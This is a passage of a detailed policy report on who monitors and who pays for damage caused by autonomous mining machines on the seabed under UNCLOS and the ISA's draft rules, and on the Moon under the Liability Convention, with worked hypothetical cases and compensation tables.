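Nobody has the job of inspecting a mine on the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty lets other parties visit one, but visitors would have to travel there and would have no power to give orders. Only the state that authorised the mission could tell the company to stop, and that state would depend mostly on the company's telemetry to monitor the mine.

A government could check from lunar orbit whether a rival's excavator had left its site, whereas nobody can see a nodule collector on the seabed from a ship above it. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the tracks that Apollo astronauts left, and other countries also have cameras in lunar orbit. Orbital images would be least useful in the permanently shadowed craters that hold the ice miners want most, because ordinary cameras see poorly there.

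### Does the industry verify itself?

Critics of seabed mining object that the company would measure its own pollution and report on its own compliance. Under the draft, this is largely true for routine data. The contractor runs the monitoring programme, writes the annual report and assesses its own performance every two years. A bracketed phrase would require an independent auditor for that assessment. Another bracketed phrase would require independent verification of the safety system every year, but delegations have proposed deleting that phrase because they think the contractor alone should be responsible.

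The draft includes outside checks. Accredited organisations would audit the contractor's environmental management system, inspectors could examine its computers without notice, and members of the public could file complaints. But inspectors working remotely would still rely on the contractor's own data. Germany's proposal would do most to change that, because it would give the ISA its own measurements to compare with the contractor's.

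Money also limits what the ISA can monitor. The Secretary-General's revised budget proposal for the whole ISA in 2027 and 2028 was $30.7 million, and France called even a 16% increase excessive. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind with their contributions. If the ISA can't afford independent instruments, it will have to rely on the company's, whatever formal powers its inspectors have.

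People inside the industry can also provide a check. The overflow during NORI's 2022 trial became news through leaked footage. In July 2026 the Council discussed a draft whistle-blowing policy for the whole ISA, and delegates agreed that the rules were better placed there than in the mining regulations alone. Many supported consulting the UN Ethics Office about handling reports and protecting people from retaliation. Mexico wanted secure reporting channels and separate treatment of complaints about ISA staff and contractors. Spain and the Bahamas asked for clarity on jurisdiction.

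Autonomous mining makes protecting whistleblowers more pressing because fewer people see what happens. More than a hundred people took part in the 2022 trial, but perhaps only a handful of engineers would see the logs of an untethered robot. Some of them might work for a software supplier in a country that is not a party to UNCLOS. If one of those engineers reported a problem, the ISA would have little power to stop the supplier from firing them.

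## Liability for damage to the seabed

If a machine damages the seabed despite the monitoring, the contractor, its sponsoring state and the ISA may each have to pay under UNCLOS. Each is liable only for its own failures, so a mine can cause damage for which nobody has to pay. Autonomous machines make this more likely, because their mistakes are harder to trace to somebody's wrongdoing.

### Who can be liable

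The contractor bears the main liability. Under Annex III of UNCLOS, it must pay for the actual amount of any damage arising from "wrongful acts in the conduct of its operations", with no cap.

The ISA is liable on the same terms for wrongful acts in using its own powers, for example if a staff member leaks a company's industrial secrets. Approving bad software might also count as a wrongful act. If the ISA approved a vehicle's stop conditions and they proved too loose, the contractor could argue that the ISA had contributed to the damage, and a tribunal could then reduce what the contractor owes. This follows from the treaty's wording, though no tribunal has considered it. The risk of liability gives the ISA, which has a small budget, a reason to avoid approving software at all.

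The sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duties, and it is exempt if it took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the contractor comply. *Environmental Liability for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* (MacMaster, 2019) adds a possible fourth party, the state whose flag the mining ship flies.

### The 2011 advisory opinion

Nauru, which sponsors NORI, wanted to know how much a sponsor could owe. It argued that a country that mines its own land risks only what it already has, whereas a seabed sponsor could face "losing more than it actually has". At Nauru's suggestion, the ISA's Council put three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber: what a sponsor must do, what it owes if its contractor breaks the rules, and what measures it has to take.

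*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) is a unanimous advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It is not legally binding, but delegates to the International Seabed Authority (ISA) still build on it. The opinion covers collecting nodules, lifting them, and separating out and dumping waste at sea, but not shipping the nodules ashore or processing them on land.

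A sponsoring state's main duty is to "ensure" that its contractor complies. The judges interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, so the state must do its utmost but does not guarantee the result. It must pass laws and regulations, enforce them, and keep them in force for as long as the contract runs. A private agreement with the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders could not check it.

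The standard of diligence rises with the risk, so mining requires more of a sponsor than exploration does. The standard can also rise as science and technology change. The judges did not discuss autonomous machines, but supervision that is adequate for a collector with a crew at the controls may be inadequate for a vehicle that nobody can watch. Diligence also includes precaution, so a sponsor must act on plausible signs of risk even when the science is incomplete. A sponsor that knew of repeated navigation faults and did nothing would probably not meet the standard.

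Sponsors also have duties of their own, which the judges called direct obligations. The most important are to:

- help the ISA to control activities in the Area;
- apply a precautionary approach;
- apply best environmental practices;
- step in if the contractor has not guaranteed that it can carry out an emergency order;
- make compensation for pollution available through the state's own legal system;
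- make sure that somebody assesses the environmental impact.

A state that fails to meet a direct obligation cannot rely on the exemption for "necessary and appropriate measures". The fourth duty, which concerns the guarantee, could be demanding when fleets are autonomous, because the guarantee must cover technical as well as financial capability. For untethered vehicles, that would presumably include the ability to recall them.

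Rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general responsibilities. The judges feared that companies would otherwise set up in developing countries in search of lighter rules. Only the precautionary approach makes some allowance for a state's capabilities.

To recover money from a sponsoring state, a claimant must prove that the state failed in its duties and that this failure caused damage. The judges ruled that causation cannot be presumed, and they rejected strict liability, which is liability without fault. The contractor and its sponsor are not jointly liable, so a claimant cannot choose which of them to pursue for the full sum. If the contractor pays in full, the sponsor owes nothing. If two states sponsor one contractor, however, either may have to pay the sponsors' entire share, unless the ISA's rules provide otherwise.

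### Damage that nobody has to pay for

These rules leave a gap when the contractor cannot pay in full and the sponsor either was diligent or was careless in a way that did not cause the damage. Some states had argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The judges found no basis for this in UNCLOS or customary international law, and suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund.

Their reading fits the treaty's text and met Nauru's main concern, but it left whoever suffers the damage to bear the loss if the contractor is insolvent. MacMaster warned that Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company then worth about C$127 million, could run into serious financial trouble with its planned mine off Papua New Guinea. Nautilus collapsed in 2019, before it had mined anything. It owned Tonga Offshore Mining, which holds an ISA exploration contract.

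Autonomy widens the second gap. If a sponsor never examines a vehicle's navigation software, and the software fails in a way that no reasonable examination would have revealed, the sponsor was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. The harder the software is to understand, the safer such a sponsor is from liability. A claimant could answer that a diligent state would have refused to sponsor a machine it could not assess. That argument is stronger than one based on the failure to examine the software, because the dive would not have happened without the sponsorship.

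### What should trigger liability?

The International Seabed Authority's draft has two competing tests for when the contractor is liable, both in the standard clauses of the mining contract. Under the first, the contractor pays for damage from its wrongful acts or omissions and those of its employees, subcontractors and agents. Under the second, it pays for all environmental damage its activities cause if the plan of work did not foresee the damage or the contractor breached a condition of approval.

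Another passage uses the term "strict liability" misleadingly. The claimant would not have to prove that the contractor acted intentionally or recklessly, but would still have to show a wrongful act. The treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents impose strict liability without requiring a wrongful act. A bracketed definition comes closer to those treaties. It would cover any unlawful act or omission that is attributable to the contractor and causes damage the plan did not anticipate and approve, even if nobody was negligent.

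The Council discussed these clauses on 16 July 2026. One participant proposed causation as the trigger for liability. A regional group wanted to limit liability to harm that contravenes the regulations and standards, which would favour a contractor whose machine failed in a way no standard addressed. Another delegate wanted to combine several liability regimes to leave no gaps, and said contractors should bear new risks as well as existing ones. Many delegates wanted to keep a reference to the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution bears its cost, but some reserved their position. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026), Canada and Spain proposed a working group on liability and offered to lead it.

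Delegates also discussed whose conduct the contract covers. One version of the clause on applicable law dropped the requirement that a contractor's "employees, subcontractors, agents" and everyone else working for it observe that law. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many Council members saw no clear reason for the deletion and asked to restore the requirement. Exploration contracts already contain it, which makes it harder for a contractor to blame its programmers. Even if it is restored, the ISA would have to enforce it through the contractor, because a supplier that never signed the contract owes the ISA nothing under it.

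### Who may claim

UNCLOS does not specify who may claim compensation. In 2011 the judges thought the claimants might include the ISA, other miners, other users of the sea and coastal states. They added that any UNCLOS party might be able to claim for damage to the environment of the Area, because each state owes the others, as a group, a duty to protect it.

The draft clause is narrower. It would make the contractor liable only "to the Authority" (the ISA), and the contractor would also have to cover the ISA's costs if someone else sued it. In July, observers objected that coastal states and Indigenous Peoples might have claims of their own. They wanted the rules to state who may claim, against whom, for which harm and in which forum.

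Most damage on the abyssal plain would cost no company or person any money, so compensation depends on whether the law covers harm to nature itself. A bracketed list in the draft includes "pure ecological loss" along with clean-up costs, restoration and lost revenue. The International Court of Justice set a precedent in 2018 when it ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica for damaging a wetland, including $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services. Costa Rica had asked for about $2.9 million for those losses. If a court valued damage to the abyssal seabed as cautiously, the award might not cover the cost of the case.

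### Parent companies

A parent company can put its seabed contract in a subsidiary that owns very little. If the subsidiary causes damage it cannot pay for, the parent normally loses only what it invested. The draft would remove that protection through a parent company liability statement, which both companies would sign and attach to the mining contract. The parent, which the draft calls the "Managing Company", would accept joint and several liability for the subsidiary's debts under the contract. The ISA could demand the full amount from either company.

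Delegates had not settled the statement by March 2026, and in July the Council's president left it for later discussion. One delegate wanted to link it to effective control, the test of who can direct the contractor. That makes sense, since a parent company with the power to overrule the contractor should not be able to avoid paying for the damage.

The statement would help most where a wealthy parent owns a thinly funded subsidiary, but it would do little if the parent itself failed, as Nautilus did. It could also be hard to enforce. UNCLOS makes the Chamber's decisions enforceable in the territory of every party, but the United States is not a party, so the ISA would have to persuade an American court to enforce the promise against an American parent.

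### The compensation fund

The ISA has taken up the judges' suggestion of a fund. *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area* (Wang, Wang and Pan, 2025) traces it from a "liability trust fund" in the 2018 draft regulations to the environmental compensation fund in the 2025 draft. The 2025 draft makes the fund a "last resort" and limits it to harm that was not foreseen in the plan of work or that results from breaching a condition of approval. It drops a 2024 proposal that the harm also be "unlawful", so the fund could pay for harm caused by a machine error even if nobody had done anything wrong.

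The ISA would have to adopt the fund's rules before it approves the first mining plan, although negotiators have not yet agreed on that deadline. The rules would cover the fund's minimum size, the standard of proof, and who may claim for what. Possible sources of money include contractors' fees, penalties, levies, payments from states, donations and investment income.

Wang and colleagues consider the fund's financing unreliable because several of its sources are voluntary. They also object that the draft has no workable test of who may claim, does not adequately define which losses the fund covers, and gives stakeholders too little information about how the fund operates. They propose ranking claimants in tiers and reserving the money for damage that nobody else will pay for.

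The international oil spill funds have steady financing because they collect money from a large, established trade. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into them according to how much they receive. Seabed mining may have only a handful of mines for years. A fund that relied on production levies would have the least money when the first mines opened and operators had the least experience. The ISA could avoid this by requiring each contractor to pay a lump sum before its first dive, but that would raise the cost of entry for developing states' contractors.

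### A collector in the wrong place

Suppose a software update introduces an error in how an untethered collector calculates its position, and the collector spends an eight-hour dive picking up nodules inside a preservation reference zone. Contractors must leave these zones unmined so that scientists can compare them with the mined area. At the average pace planned for the Eureka III trial, the collector would cover about 940 square metres, less than four tennis courts.

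The cost could still be high. Draft criteria for these zones require them to stay free of mining impacts until monitoring ends, years after the mine has closed. If scientists can no longer rely on the zone, the contractor may have to find another and measure the new zone's natural variation over several years. In July, observers asked for rules on zones that a contractor damages by accident.

**Was it a wrongful act?** The contractor would argue that it had tested the vehicle properly and that nobody could have foreseen the error. That defence works only if "wrongful" means careless. Under the articles of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation, with no separate proof of fault. If the same test applied to contractors and the plan of work forbade mining in the zone, the contractor's act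 would be wrongful however careful it was. The contractor's best reply is a clause requiring it to carry out its obligations "with due diligence", which it could interpret as a promise to try hard.

The contractor might also argue that the choice of route was the machine's act. The draft attributes to the contractor the acts of people who work for it, and software is not a person. But the contractor chose the vehicle, installed the update and launched the dive, which are ordinary corporate acts. A tribunal could consider those acts without deciding whether a machine can act wrongfully.

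The force majeure clause, which excuses a contractor for events it could not reasonably prevent or control, would probably not help either. It excludes events caused by the contractor's own actions or by a failure to follow good industry practice. A fault in the contractor's navigation system would almost certainly not qualify, though a freak current might.

Under the causation test, an unforeseeable error strengthens the claim against the contractor, who pays for damage not foreseen in the plan of work. But this gives contractors a reason to list as many kinds of damage as possible in their plans. A contractor could write that vehicles may occasionally stray up to 500 metres, then argue that it had foreseen the resulting damage. The Council could prevent this by using the words "anticipated and approved" from the bracketed definition, so that a warning in an annex would not count as permission.

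The International Seabed Authority would normally have to prove that the collector entered the damaged area and caused the harm, but the main evidence would be the vehicle's logs, which the contractor keeps. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area. A tribunal could apply the same reasoning to a company that controls the only record of a dive. A clause that presumed the contractor responsible whenever its logs were missing or altered would be more dependable than relying on a tribunal's reasoning.

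### Can anyone sue the software maker?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, looks promising. It covers software as well as physical products, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts may presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces through later updates, such as the collector's.

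But the directive gives rights only to natural persons. They can claim for death or injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss of non-professional data. A technician crushed by a faulty vehicle on deck could claim. The ISA, the sponsoring state and the contractor could not, and harm to the seabed is not a listed loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

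American law would probably not help much either. In *East River Steamship* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to let the charterers of oil tankers sue a turbine maker in tort for repairs and lost income, leaving them only claims under their contracts. An older rule, from *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), generally bars claims for purely financial loss by parties whose own property was not damaged. The ISA does not own the seabed, so it would have to argue that acting for humankind is close enough to ownership.

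The remaining source of liability is the contract between the mining company and its software supplier. Software licences commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid and exclude indirect losses, so a supplier might refund a year's fees for an error that cost millions. A bracketed clause in the draft would make the contractor responsible for the adequacy of the goods and services it buys. This would strengthen the ISA's position against the contractor but give it no claim against the supplier. The ISA could go further and refuse to approve a plan of work unless the suppliers of critical software had accepted a minimum level of liability.

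### Who would pay for the collector's mistake

In a hypothetical case, the damage comes to $30 million, mostly the cost of replacing the zone, and the contractor has $5 million in cash and $10 million in insurance.

| Payer | When it pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and its insurer | The act was wrongful, or the Council adopts the causation test | $15 million, which is all they have |
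| Parent company | It signed the liability statement, and a court will enforce it | The remaining $15 million, if it can afford it |
| Sponsoring state | Its own failure caused the damage | Up to $15 million if nobody else has paid it, otherwise nothing |
| Software or vehicle maker | It broke its contract with the mining company | Whatever the contract allows, and to the mining company, not the ISA |
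| Compensation fund | Nobody else will pay, and the claim meets rules not yet written | Up to $15 million, if the fund holds that much |

If a tribunal decided that the error was not wrongful, and the Council had not adopted the causation test, the first two rows would fall to zero. The sponsor would probably owe nothing, because its liability depends on damage from a contractor's breach. The fund, which does not exist yet, would have to cover the whole $30 million.

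### Three remedies

MacMaster argues for robust strict liability, which would end the dispute about wrongful acts and put the cost on the company that chose the machine and profits from it. The main legal objection is that Annex III of UNCLOS refers to "wrongful acts" and the ISA's regulations rank below the treaty, so a contractor could challenge a regulation that made it pay when it had committed none. To avoid this, observers have suggested defining a wrongful act to include any harm "of a type or scale" that the plan of work did not approve. The judges in 2011 also left room for the law to develop. The practical objection is that the oil and nuclear treaties pair strict liability with a cap, and miners would surely ask for one too. A low cap would leave most of a large loss to the fund.

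Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that a contractor cannot pay for damage. The draft already requires insurance, which the contractor would have to keep after the contract ends. But insurers have no record of losses from commercial seabed mines to help them set prices, and some damage might be discovered only decades later. Insurers could also exclude software faults or ecological loss, the two items that matter most here.

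Britain's law on self-driving cars offers a useful model. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This gives insurers good reason to examine the software before selling a policy. On the seabed, however, an insurer might recover little from a software maker that had capped its liability by contract.

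The third remedy is a one-sentence contract clause making the contractor responsible for everything its vehicles do, whoever wrote the software and whether or not anyone could have foreseen the error. This fits UNCLOS better than full strict liability because it only attributes the act to the contractor. The ISA would still have to show that the act broke a rule.

Contractors could fairly object to paying for damage done by a vehicle that a hacker had hijacked. The main treaty on oil spills exempts a shipowner if a third party caused the damage deliberately, and the ISA could copy that exception for contractors that had met a set standard of cybersecurity. An objection that is harder to answer is that the rule gives software makers, who know the product best, less reason to prevent damage. A large mining company could insist that its supplier share the cost, but a small contractor with only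 one possible supplier probably could not. The rule also would not help if the contractor had no money, so the ISA would still need a guarantee from the parent company or an insurance policy before the first dive.

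## Liability for damage in space

A seabed contractor pays for the damage it causes. When a company's machine causes damage in space, the space treaties make the states that launched it liable instead of the company, though those states' own laws may let them recover the money from the company. The detailed rules are in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention. According to the law firm Ashurst, 100 states have ratified it.

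### What the Liability Convention covers

A lunar mission often has several launching states, because the state that procures a launch and the state that hosts it both qualify. Each is liable to the victim for the full amount of the damage. A state that pays can recover a share from the others, and partners may agree on the shares beforehand, but the victim can still choose which state to pursue.

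What the victim must prove depends on where the damage happens:

- **On the Earth's surface, or to an aircraft in flight:** liability is absolute, so the victim has to show only that the object caused the damage. The launching state's main defence is that the claimant's side caused it deliberately or through gross negligence.
- **Anywhere else:** a launching state pays for damage to another state's space object, or to people or property on board, only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible".

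Chatzipanagiotis (2020) explains in *Whose Fault Is It?* why liability is absolute for damage on the ground but depends on fault in space. People on the ground took no part in the risky activity, whereas space operators have accepted similar risks. The fault rule covers damage "elsewhere", which includes the Moon and the asteroids, so it would apply to nearly every mining accident. Absolute liability would apply only if something a company sent back to Earth caused damage there, for example if a capsule of platinum hit a house.

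The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It does not mention the space environment. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon, but a state that pollutes a crater owes no compensation under the Convention unless the pollution also harms a person or somebody's property.

The Convention also does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals, or to foreigners who are helping to operate the object. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, warns that this exclusion will matter more as missions involve more launching states. Read literally, it would leave an American mining company without a treaty claim if a rover launched from Florida hit its equipment, no matter who owned the rover.

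The negotiators knew that they had concentrated on objects falling to Earth. Li cites one account that they expected to need a separate treaty once people were often in space. The parties to the Moon Agreement likewise recognise that more detailed arrangements on liability may become necessary as activity on the Moon grows, but nobody has drafted them.

### One claim in half a century

The only formal claim under the Convention concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories. According to Li, the clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed only its extra costs, C$6,041,174.70, and settled in April 1981 for about C$3 million, roughly a fifth of what it had spent.

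The debris had not directly damaged anyone's property, so Canada argued that the clean-up was necessary to prevent harm. The *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) mentions doubts about whether the incident met the Convention's threshold for damage. Li treats the claim as a useful model for recovering the cost of containment. The claim is a weak precedent for the Moon, however, because Canada was cleaning up its own territory and no state has territory there.

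Cosmos 954 fell under absolute liability, so nobody had to prove fault, but a claim over the collision of 10 February 2009 would have required proof of it. Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military one, hit each other almost 800 kilometres above Siberia and broke into some 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Russia could have answered an American claim by pointing out that only Iridium 33 could steer. The United States could have replied that Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. No binding rule required Russia to remove its satellite or Iridium to avoid it, and neither government filed a claim. Russia had also launched Iridium 33, so it was a launching state of both satellites.

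In an earlier collision, in 1996, a fragment of a European Ariane rocket struck the French satellite Cerise. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) describes this as the first verified collision between two artificial objects in space. Here too, France would have had to claim against itself, because Ariane rockets take off from French Guiana. No tribunal has yet ruled on what fault means in space.

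### Fault without a standard of care

According to Li, the Convention's drafters deliberately left fault undefined because accidents in space seemed unlikely and a dispute over the standard could have delayed the treaty for a long time. Perry thinks fault can mean negligence (creating an unreasonable, foreseeable risk) but notes that the evidence often stays in space. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026), a paper on removing orbital debris, calls the fault rule "nearly inoperative in practice" because investigators often cannot establish whose object did the damage. Establishing this should be easier at a lunar mine, where only a few machines will be working and each leaves tracks.

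Autonomy makes the rest of the case harder to prove. A claimant must show that somebody was careless, that the carelessness led the software to act as it did, and that this act caused the damage. *Space AI* (2025) points out that international law does not explain how to judge fault when an accident results from a model's error, conditions unlike its training data, or behaviour its designers never programmed.

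Chatzipanagiotis expects claims to fail most often at the link between the carelessness and the software's act. Law usually requires that the damage be a foreseeable result of the wrong, and an operator may be unable to foresee what a self-learning system will compute. The difficulty depends on how narrowly a tribunal defines what had to be foreseen. An operator who sends a rover to a crowded ice deposit can predict that it might hit something, even if nobody could have predicted that it would mistake a particular shadow for flat ground. A tribunal that asked about the general kind of harm could find it foreseeable without understanding the software.

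Satellite operators already work without an agreed standard for avoiding collisions. In 2021 a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb spacecraft came dangerously close, and both companies' automated systems detected the danger. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, recounts that the near miss led to an argument about how such systems should communicate and avoid each other. SpaceX made tens of thousands of autonomous avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024, although no binding right-of-way rule determines which satellite should move. There is no such rule for rovers on the Moon either.

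### Who should answer for the software?

Chatzipanagiotis has the simplest answer to a state that blames the machine for damage. The paper argues that software is a component of the space object and that the "person" whose fault counts is the entity that operates it, so autonomy doesn't change whose conduct the state is responsible for. This is persuasive, but it only settles whose conduct matters, and the claimant still has to show what the operator did wrong.

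Some scholars would therefore rely on the general law of state responsibility, under which a breach of an obligation is enough, without proof of fault. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, examine this as one way to close what they call a liability gap. Wedenig goes further in *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025), arguing for a shift to general international law because the space treaties are poorly suited to advanced AI. A rover collision would most plausibly breach the duty of due regard for other states' interests. A tribunal would then have to decide how much care "due" regard requires, which is much the same question it would face under the fault rule.

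Another approach looks for fault earlier, in the decision to send the machine. According to Chatzipanagiotis, a tribunal could examine the quality and quantity of the training data, the testing, the updates, the warnings to users, and whether a person could step in. This suits rovers well, but there is no agreement on how much testing is enough. In Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, Gabriele Redigonda suggests measuring diligence against non-binding guidelines, such as those the UN space committee adopted in 2019 on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Li calls for AI-specific standards that are stricter where people have less control. Under either proposal, a careful operator would owe nothing if its well-tested rover still crashed.

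Extending the strict liability rule for damage on Earth to damage in space would cover that case. The operator holds the logs and chose the software, so it is better placed than the victim to explain an accident. Chatzipanagiotis objects that the rule exists to protect bystanders, and two space operators are not bystanders to each other. In a collision, strict liability could also be circular, since each side would owe the other for its damage. He adds that states are extremely reluctant even to discuss binding new rules. His objections are stronger for collisions between miners than for a leak that drifts onto another country's telescope, where only one side created the danger.

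Li, by contrast, would relax absolute liability on Earth by requiring victims on the ground to prove fault if the launching state had properly certified the AI system. This seems a poor choice because it shifts the cost of unpredictable software to people who had no say in its use. But Li would keep the present rule until there are accepted certification standards.

Air law offers a possible middle course. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) considers adapting the liability and insurance models of aviation and shipping, including the Montreal Convention on air travel. Under that treaty, an airline is liable for a passenger's injury or death up to a fixed sum without proof of fault, and beyond that sum unless it shows that it was not negligent. A similar rule for rovers would put the burden of explaining the software on the party that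 has it. Perry doubts that states would agree to reverse the burden of proof.

Li would also extend liability to private companies and to any state that procures or controls the AI. McGill's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* explores whether the software developer's state might bear responsibility under the existing Outer Space Treaty. Either approach would help most when the launching state had nothing to do with the navigation system, though Li's would require amending the Convention.

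Chatzipanagiotis expects insurance to matter most in practice, especially first-party insurance, under which an owner insures its own equipment and can claim regardless of who was to blame. This avoids disputes about fault, but Perry objects that it also spares careless operators any penalty.

### Two rovers at one ice deposit

In a 2017 moot court, law students argued a fictional case, set in 2027, in which a rover from the state of Titan hits a lunar processing station belonging to Perovsk. The International Institute of Space Law's *Best Memorial 2017 Applicant* (2017) argues that Titan must pay Perovsk, while the Institute's *Best Memorial 2017 Respondent* (2017) denies that Titan is liable under the Convention.

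A simpler accident shows how the rules would work. Suppose a Luxembourg company and a Japanese company each have an autonomous rover in the same dark crater, both launched from Florida. While neither rover has contact with Earth, the Luxembourg rover drives into the Japanese one and wrecks it. The Luxembourg rover's coolant line splits and leaks into the ice.

Luxembourg is a launching state of the rover that did the damage because it procured the launch, assuming that its company's order counts as the state's. The United States is also a launching state because it provided the launch site. Japan could pursue either, but Luxembourg is the easier target. The fault rule covers damage by the object of "another" launching state, and the United States could object that it is a launching state of both rovers. Perovsk had the same difficulty in the moot, because Titan's rover had taken off from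 Perovsk's territory. Perovsk's lawyers argued that the Convention allows claims between co-launching states.

Chatzipanagiotis suggests judging fault by the minimum standard of a reasonable human operator, so an operator is at fault if such a person would most likely have avoided the damage. Someone driving by radio would probably have seen the Japanese rover and stopped. Luxembourg could answer that nobody can drive a rover by radio without contact, and Chatzipanagiotis accepts that the comparison makes no sense for tasks that people cannot do. Japan would do better to ask for the test records. If the company tested its rover only among stationary boulders, even though it knew that a rival was working nearby, Japan would have a strong case.

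To establish causation, Japan would argue that a test with moving obstacles would have exposed the error. It would need the Luxembourg company's logs to prove this. If the company could not produce them, a tribunal might draw the same kind of inference as in *Corfu Channel*. Perovsk relied on that case in its memorial when Titan failed to produce its rover's records.

**Recoverable loss.** The sums below are invented, and they assume that Japan proves both fault and causation.

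| Loss | Amount | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| The Japanese rover | $40 million | Luxembourg or the United States |
| Ice in the rover's tank | $1 million | The same, because it was property on board |
| Ice piled on the ground next to the rover | $3 million | Doubtful, because it was not on board anything |
| Sales lost until a new rover arrives | $15 million | Disputed |
| Spoiled ice that nobody had dug up | $20 million | Nobody |
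| The ice's value to science | No price | Nobody |

Japan could count on $41 million of the $79 million. Li reports that scholars disagree about indirect losses such as the lost sales. Japan might rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty for the ice on the ground. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* describes that article as very broad, with no explicit requirement of fault, but the article has no claims procedure of its own. The ice still in the crater belonged to no one, so spoiling it damaged nobody's property, even if the Japanese company had spent years finding it. If Japan failed to prove fault, its company would recover nothing under the Convention.

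Suppose the coolant also ruined a South Korean instrument nearby. South Korea could claim its full loss from either Japan or Luxembourg if either had been at fault. If nobody could establish their shares of the fault, the two would split the cost equally.

Japan would have a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If another year of negotiation failed, either state could demand a three-member Claims Commission. Appointing the members could take six months, and the commission would normally have a year to decide, so an award might come three and a half years after the crash. The award would be binding only if both states had agreed to that; otherwise they would only have to consider it in good faith.

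The Japanese company could go to court instead, but Japan could not pursue the same loss under the Convention at the same time. An American court would be a poor choice. Perry explains that the US Supreme Court's 1993 ruling on a death in Antarctica, which, like space, has no sovereign, appears to bar negligence suits against the US government over accidents in space. A court in Luxembourg looks better, because Luxembourg's space resources law holds its companies liable for damage from their missions. But Perry thinks judges in any country might decline to hear a case about conduct and harm that both took place in space.

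### Selling a spacecraft after launch

A launching state keeps that status permanently, because the Convention ties it to the launch and has no provision for a later sale. If the Luxembourg company sold its rover, already on the Moon, to a Brazilian firm and the rover then hit something, Brazil would not be a launching state, because it neither launched the rover nor procured its launch. Luxembourg and the United States would still be launching states, but they pay only for their own fault or that of people for whom they are responsible, and the careless operator would now be Brazilian. On this reading of the text, nobody would have to pay under the Convention.

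Brazil would probably become responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, because its national now operates the rover. A victim could base a claim on that responsibility, but could not use the Liability Convention's procedure to pursue it. If the rover's return capsule later hit a house, Luxembourg would be absolutely liable even though it no longer supervised the machine.

Governments can deal with both problems as part of the sale. Luxembourg could refuse to approve a transfer until Brazil promised to cover any claims. Brazil could also agree to be treated as a launching state, since the Convention allows states to supplement it by agreement. Brazil's promise would not stop a victim from claiming compensation from Luxembourg. The UN General Assembly has encouraged states to share their practice on such transfers and to tell the UN when supervision of a spacecraft changes, but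 neither request is binding.

### Partners who agree not to sue

Space agencies that work together usually avoid the fault rule. Under Article 16 of the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the partner states waive their claims against one another for damage from station operations, so each bears its own losses. Each must also require its contractors and users to make the same waiver. The exceptions include claims for injury or death and for damage caused by wilful misconduct.

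Chatzipanagiotis notes that such agreements override the Convention for the partners but cannot bind anyone else. American law also requires companies involved in a licensed commercial launch to waive claims against one another. Signatories to the Artemis Accords are expected to settle liability in separate bilateral agreements, which could contain similar waivers for lunar work.

A cross-waiver makes losses predictable for partners at a shared mine, and no one has to reconstruct what a rover's software was doing. But a partner that installs a badly tested update pays nothing for the machines it wrecks, because the waiver's exception for wilful misconduct does not cover carelessness. If Japan and Luxembourg and their companies had signed such a waiver, the Japanese company would have had to claim even the $41 million from its own insurer. South Korea could still have claimed for its instrument.

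Partners could keep most of the benefit by adding an exception for damage a machine causes while running software its owner had not tested with the other partners' machines. Such use would be easier to prove than fault in general, since the partners would need only the test records and the software's version number.

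## Sharing the money and other benefits

UNCLOS requires the ISA to share the proceeds of seabed mining equitably, but its members have not settled how much miners will pay or who will receive the money. Under the proposals so far, most governments would get too little to notice in a national budget. A few countries that mine the same metals on land could lose more than the ISA collects.

### What a miner would pay

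Under the June 2026 draft from the International Seabed Authority, a contractor would pay a royalty on the ore it sells or removes once commercial production starts. The draft gives no rate and leaves that to a technical standard, which the Council has not adopted. The method of calculation is further along. It appears in the International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Suspense Document* (2025), a compilation of technical passages that negotiators took out of the main text:

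*Royalty = r × Σ (Q × g × p)*

Here *r* is the royalty rate, *Q* is the weight of a shipment, *g* is the fraction of the ore made up of a given metal, and *p* is that metal's average listed price. The sum covers nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese in every shipment over six months. A contractor would owe the royalty on the listed value of the metal even if a smelter had paid much less for the ore.

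The following example uses grades typical of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and round prices chosen for illustration.

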